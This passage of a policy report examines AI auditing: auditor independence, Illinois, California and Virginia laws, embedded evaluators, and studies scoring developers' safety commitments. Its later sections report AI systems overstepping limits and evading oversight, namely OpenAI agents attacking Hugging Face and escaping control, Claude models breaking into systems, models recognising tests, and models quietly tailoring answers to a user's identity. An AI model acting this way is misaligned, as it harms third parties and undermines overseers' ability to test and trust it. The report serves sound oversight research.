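| A body that audits the auditors | Nobody notices careless or dishonest audits | It needs scarce experts of its own and access to the same secrets |

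Gujarat's old system already included versions of rotation and accreditation, and auditors still passed most of the excessive readings. These remedies may prevent other problems, but they look weak as long as the client chooses and pays the auditor. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not include it in the reforms it adopted in 2002.

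Random assignment would be hard to introduce for frontier developers today. If only three organisations can do a thorough audit, and one of them already advises the developer, the draw is between two. But most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, and an oversight body could do that by appointing the auditor itself. A draw also prevents that body from favouring anyone.

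A pool would make audits more expensive. The fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, because it covered work that auditors had been skipping. Rechecking a fifth of the findings might add about a fifth to the bill, or $200,000 for a $1 million audit. Any company that can train a frontier model can afford this. Deciding who should run the pool is harder, because an industry body that depends on the same six companies would also have a conflict of interest.

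Auditors can also depend on a developer without taking a fee. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on a California state senator's website, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's conclusions were biased, but few nonprofits could easily pay such a bill, so a developer could limit an investigation by providing less free access. A pool could cover computing costs as well as fees.

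Publishing the terms is the easiest remedy to adopt immediately. METR already does some of this. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one. An appendix explains how METR worked and what differed between the two, so readers can see how its opinion changed as Anthropic prepared to revise the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This statement lets readers judge how much they are missing.

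### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, can be used by an accreditation body to check a certifier's staff and procedures. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, which describes their reliance on income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Certifiers must manage this threat but may still accept payment from the clients they certify.

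ISO/IEC 42006 can help a buyer decide whether to trust a certificate, but not whom to hire to test a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An evaluation firm could then hold an endorsement for testing cyber capabilities without also being qualified to examine board minutes.

They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen American financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also run the back-checks, and might assign auditors and hold the pooled money. Its main drawback is that it would compete with auditors for the same few experts. If it hired ten of the best people in the field,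 the checks on audits might improve while the audits themselves got worse.

### What Illinois, California and Virginia enacted

Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026.

| Law | Became law | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | 8 April 2026 | In force since 1 July 2026, with a study due by 1 November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027, with annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
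| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027, with criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Register due by 1 January 2029, when a ban on unregistered auditors begins |

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires developers to be audited, and Illinois was the first state to require this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

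The Illinois rules on independence cover only the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, and must list everyone involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The law doesn't require rotation, a cooling-off period or back-checks. An auditor with a reputation for leniency would therefore have the same advantage as in Gujarat.

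The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit provision doesn't mention interviews, so an auditor who wants to question the engineers should have that right written into the contract. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

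The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses what to redact, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. If Larkfield redacted the paragraph on its missing tests and falsely cited cybersecurity, the Attorney General might have trouble discovering that the reason was false.

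California took a different approach and regulated the auditors. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the developer's control. The organizations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending them for reasons such as misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version would have set up a permanent standards commission. That commission would have been closer to an auditor of auditors.

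No developer has to use a designated organisation. Early versions of the law offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits, but under the enacted version an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm. This seems a sensible compromise, because a jury can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the developer in the matter under audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. An auditor who wants a well-paid job at Larkfield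 can therefore apply the day after finishing the report. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

The most useful provision may be that audit reports must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. Auditors must also keep the supporting documents for ten years, so somebody could recheck an audit long after a model's release.

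The ban on unregistered auditors covers only audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", although the Transparency Coalition describes it as applying to AI audits in general. An audit carried out only to satisfy the September accord may therefore fall outside the ban. An audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework would probably be covered, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

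The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative argued that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The objection has some force, since auditors register mainly by submitting information about themselves and paying a fee, and a careless customer might mistake a registration number for a sign of quality. SB 813 only partly addresses this problem, because the state's criteria should exist a year before the register opens, but registered auditors don't have to meet them. The California Legislature had an estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill.

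Virginia has only commissioned a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organisations. The commission must consider existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. If it favours a framework, it will also assess whether licensing is practical, according to BillTrack50. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the study's budget as $25,000, which might pay for a good review of existing research but hardly for original research. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

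### Evaluators with a desk at the company

While the states were writing rules for visiting auditors, two developers invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement for frontier companies in September, and Anthropic announced its own with METR a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

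| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

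Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so not all of them can publish freely. At OpenAI, the agreed scopes matter most, because an organisation that may examine only one kind of risk can write an accurate report while a problem develops in an area that nobody is examining. The power to request delays also matters, because even a short delay could postpone a critical finding until after the launch it might have stopped.

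Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The staff have similar access but not the same authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders. Anthropic invited METR's staff, and no law requires it to keep them. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The bill had not become law by early December.

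Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding evaluators was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, said auditors might get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. This can happen without any payment, so a pool wouldn't prevent it.

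Yet Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to people, and an evaluator who sits near the safety team can ask about a dropped test the same afternoon. The familiarity that makes staff willing to talk may also make evaluators reluctant to write down what they hear.

For frontier developers, the benefit is probably worth the risk, because much of the relevant information is never written down and models change so quickly. The evaluator's organisation can also limit the risk. It could keep the arrangement but move individuals to another company after a year or so, which would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation. It could also have colleagues who have never worked at the developer review the evidence and decide how serious each finding is. METR now has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare their practices, though the two companies' reports would share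 any blind spots METR has.

Redactions are harder to deal with. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove information that was sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Some details would help an attacker, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. The weakness of the proposal is that the developer decides which details to remove. An outside arbitrator with the right security clearance could settle disputes, but one more person would then see the secrets.

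### When staff talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. On 9 October 2026, about a month before it announced its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

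According to OpenAI, the three committed a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

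Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A developer needs rules about secrets, and an employee with good reasons for talking to an evaluator could still break them. But the dismissals' effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who has read about them and knows that a test is missing may decide it is safer not to tell METR.

The Illinois law would give that engineer only limited help. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with authority to investigate. This list doesn't include the outside auditor, even though the law requires the developer to hire one. Legislators could add the auditor. Until they do, developers and evaluators can agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss without asking a manager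 first, give every employee a copy, and let staff contact the evaluators through a channel the company doesn't monitor. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, but staff would share them only with people who have already signed a confidentiality agreement.

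## How far developers have met the standards they accepted

Most of the evidence so far on how well developers keep their promises comes from researchers who score what companies publish. Embedded evaluators may eventually provide evidence too, but the first of them started work only in October 2026.

The study that most directly tests whether developers kept their promises covers the commitments AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. Like the September 2026 accord, the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and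 nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the eight commitments using the original wording. A company earned a point if its own documents, gathered by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

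The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta got 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, or about seven per company, so the order of the leading companies means little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too wide for these disagreements to explain.

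Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but only five companies scored at all and none got more than two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 21%.) Of the other results Wang and colleagues highlight, the lowest was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

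Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got these points because they make no audio or images. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A company could therefore earn a point by doing something relevant without keeping the promise.

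It is also hard to tell whether signing changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure a pledge's effect, somebody would have to score companies before and after they sign.

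### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The next large set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, organised by the British and South Korean governments. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and how the company would stay below it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The details of these thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

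Anyone can check whether a company published a framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories. Ten of them appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, as it stood in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI do not. xAI's document was a draft, and the company said it would publish a final version within three months but took about six.

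The count depends on whether it includes companies that joined later. Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16 signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, two years after signing. It also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

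### How good the published frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored the text of each framework and published a quotation and a reason for every score. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI's scale gives a company 0% for a principle its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment.

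Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The last column of the table shows the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
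| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

It may be somewhat unfair to measure a young industry against nuclear power on risk analysis, where even the combined framework (last column) gets only 39%. The comparison is fairer for governance, because other developers have already written most of what the typical framework lacks. For example, seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit.

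The other weak areas were finding risks that nobody has thought of yet, containing a model that escapes human control, and stating how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on stating acceptable risk, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining how to measure them. Defining intolerable risk was central to what the companies promised in Seoul, so a company could publish its framework on time and still largely fail to keep that part of the promise.

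These percentages measure only the content of the companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework may not reflect what a company does, so Cohere, which scored 8%, could be keeping its promises more fully than Anthropic, which scored 34%. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, and companies have revised several of the frameworks since the study.

Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened a company's commitments without a clear justification. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. This may be reasonable, since a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals carry on. But the Seoul text had no exception for competitors, so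 a company can now follow its own framework fully and still depart from what it signed in 2024.

### The AI Safety Index, and two raters on one company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers about twice a year on a much wider range of subjects. The fourth edition of its index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts received evidence dated up to 3 June, including company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and survey responses from five of the nine companies. The experts graded the domains they knew about and chose their own weights for the indicators.

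| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

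Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got higher than a D+.

A company can get a bad grade in the index without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they had not promised to publish the frameworks they lack. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, though they can for the White House study.

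Anthropic's framework is a good case for comparing raters because their rubrics are closely related. For the safety-frameworks domain, the institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds fairly good, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which sounds like a clear failure.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in the six months between the two gradings. Most of it probably comes from what each rater counted as full marks. Stelling and colleagues measured frameworks against mature high-risk industries, while the experts had a general grading scale and a lot of discretion. Both put Anthropic first, so the ranking is more reliable here than the absolute scores. A government department that required "at least 50%" from its suppliers would exclude every developer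 under SaferAI's scoring, while one that required "at least a C" from the institute would admit three.

### A missing safeguard and an undisclosed one look the same

All three studies depend largely on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues give a zero both to a company that has no protection for its weights and to one that has excellent protection but keeps it secret. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem and says it also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

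The uncertainty can be very large. On weight security, the average of 17% corresponds to 8 points out of a possible 48 (three indicators for each of 16 companies). If everything the companies published is true, they could have had anywhere from 8 to 48 of these safeguards, or 17% to 100%. If some companies exaggerated, the number could be lower than 8. Reading the same documents more carefully wouldn't narrow this range.

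Outsiders can see whether a company has published what it promised to publish, so public evidence is enough to judge the Seoul deadline and most of the White House commitment on public reporting. It is a poor guide to security and internal controls. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security based on published documents, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

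A survey can fill some gaps, but it relies on companies' word and their willingness to reply. xAI's grade fell from D to F when it failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. The drop may partly reflect worse practices and partly the missing answers. A similar problem arose in 2023, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored company policies against British government guidance. Google DeepMind got 75% and lost marks mainly because it was still preparing its policy on scaling up capabilities safely. Readers couldn't tell how much of that work the company had already done.

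### Late and missing documents in 2025

Several disputes in 2025 were about model cards and system cards, which outsiders can check easily. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House it would report on significant new models. Google said the release was experimental, and published a short card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need a separate one because it wasn't a frontier model.

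xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, and an adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For about six weeks, until xAI published a card in August, outsiders had no way to examine those tests. None of these disputes could lead to a penalty under California's SB 53, because it took effect only in January 2026.

### The complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

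The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special protections at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

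OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It argued that the protections are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. It said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this model did not have that ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

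One disagreement is about what the framework meant on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argues that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have resolved that before the release. This is a reasonable demand, because a developer that can interpret a rule at the moment it applies can almost always comply. The other disagreement is factual and harder to settle. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. An auditor could examine those tests, but outsiders mostly have to trust the result.

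The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed by early December.

The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, alleging at least three violations during the year. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the requirements of California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such ratings.

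OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. This answers part of the complaint, because OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating under the older framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the reply does not answer the complaint about that category.

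The public documents don't show whether OpenAI skipped the ratings or made them and kept them private. An investigator could find out quickly by asking for the dated assessment of each model. If the ratings exist, the remaining dispute is whether OpenAI had to publish them, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the company followed its framework. No finding on this complaint had been announced by early December either.

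### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

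According to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The court had not decided the case by early December, so these remain allegations.

The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so the case could still rely on SB 53. The complaint probably uses the older laws partly because they let a court order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

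No public scoring exercise could have produced the figure of 80 incidents. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and the complaint alleges that even then the company responded mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had come first in the White House study and led the institute's risk assessment domain. Both results still stand, because they measured published documents and predate the attack. But neither study tested whether OpenAI's internal controls worked, so a customer could not have relied on the results to show that they did.

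### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Google's "experimental" release, OpenAI's "not a frontier model" and the missing "long-range autonomy" are all cases in which the company answered that the duty did not apply, a judgement it had made itself. New York City's experience suggests that this problem can persist even when audits are compulsory.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on its output alone, giving that output more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule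 other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own practice meets this definition, and an employer that decides it doesn't is not required to publish anything.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than one employer in twenty, and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators couldn't conclude that the rest had broken the law, because an employer without a report might not use the kind of software the law covers, or might have decided that its software was out of scope.

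The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement of the law and published its findings in December 2025. The responsible city department depended on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline failed to reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

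The city could easily fix part of this by making employers publish a statement whether or not they consider their software in scope. An employer that considered its software out of scope would have to give the reason and name the manager who decided. Candidates and officials would then have something specific to dispute. The same rule would suit AI developers that exempt a model from their own frameworks. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex when it published its reason for leaving out the safeguards, which critics could then challenge within days.

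## Why a conforming developer can still be unsafe

A developer could rate every model, publish every document on time and pass an independent audit without anyone lying, and its models could still do serious harm. The auditor may have examined the wrong system, or examined the right one before somebody changed it. A model may have behaved differently in tests than it does in use. Staff may have kept excellent records of work that didn't reduce the risk, or the standard may have left out the hazard.

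### Auditing the wrong part of the company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways an auditor can assess that part correctly but still misjudge the company.

**Portfolio blindness** occurs when an audit covers only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. The developer has many others, such as unfinished versions, previews for partners, models adapted for one customer, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly report that Lark 3 is well controlled without looking at the unfiltered model that only Larkfield's staff use. A reader who took the report as a verdict on all of Larkfield's systems would overlook the riskiest one.

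**Configuration drift** happens when the weights stay the same but the settings around them change, or differ from the ones the auditor tested. These settings include standing instructions, filters, memory, tools such as Lark 3's web browser, and the rules that route each request to one of several models. If Larkfield sends some requests at busy times to a cheaper model with a weaker filter, an auditor who tests at night may never encounter that model.

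A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call **non-compositional safety**. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to the same harm when a program gives it tools and has it work through a long series of small steps. Judging a system by its model alone can also make the system look less safe than it is, because strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

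A **boundary mismatch** is strong security around the product but weak security around the company's secrets. A thief who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters the auditor tested. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Auditors make these errors partly because it is easy to examine what is "most legible". A public product has documentation and a login page, which an internal tool may lack.

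A narrow audit costs less, and it may be enough for a hospital that buys only one product, as long as the report states its scope clearly. The case for narrow audits is weaker for severe risks, since an internal model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Researchers have not yet developed a standard method for combining this evidence, so the overall verdict still depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

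### Evidence that goes out of date

Even if a developer puts an expiry date on every document, its staff still have to recognise changes that make the evidence out of date sooner. Suppose Larkfield makes 50 changes to Lark 3 in a year, and each has a 2% chance of undermining the auditor's conclusion. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one change does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Yet staff who considered each change separately could honestly judge every one too minor to report.

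Results can also differ greatly between versions with similar names. After Claude models broke into real systems during safety tests, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Nobody could have predicted one Mythos version's score from the other's.

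Evidence that a model is safe can go out of date as the developer improves the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by outside reviewers, points out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to develop abilities whose absence was the reason for thinking the model safe. The reviewers wanted the argument to include the signs that would show it no longer held.

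DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. It assumes that if a model stays under the threshold, any models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. This is sensible if abilities grow steadily, but a sudden jump between two tests could use up the whole margin, and the developer can only estimate from past progress how large the margin should be.

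### Tests that mislead

An assessor usually wants to know how a model will behave with customers, but can observe only how it behaves in a test, which the model can sometimes recognise as one. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic said this didn't undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but called it an "urgent sign" that test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

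Realistic scenarios may not be enough, because models also adapt to the person who seems to be asking. The Transluce experiment of August 2026 is the most detailed evidence for this. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They supplied each identity's name, email address and occupation through Claude Code, a coding tool that already includes a user's email address in what the model reads. Each identity then gave the model four kinds of task, with 100 items in each set-up:

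- Choose what to do in an ethical dilemma, and estimate how likely it is to act that way.
- Estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question.
- Grade an AI assistant's answer from 1 to 10.
- Respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity, so the answers should have been the same for everyone. But on average, Claude gave slightly more cautious answers to well-known people in AI than to ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard questions, and it graded 0.11 points lower. The effect was much larger for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence about its own actions fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious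 when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

Zhong and colleagues then tested 24 models from six families with the user identified as Askell. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence about their own actions than they did with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The models seldom explained the change in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63%.

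A shift of one or two points would change an auditor's verdict only if the model was already close to the limit. Zhong and colleagues also found no average difference in outright refusals and say the behaviour is not obviously harmful so far. But evaluators often use invented names and companies in their tests, so they may systematically miss behaviour that appears only with real people.

Other evidence suggests that oversight is becoming harder in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that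 more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which OpenAI has relied on for much of its oversight so far.

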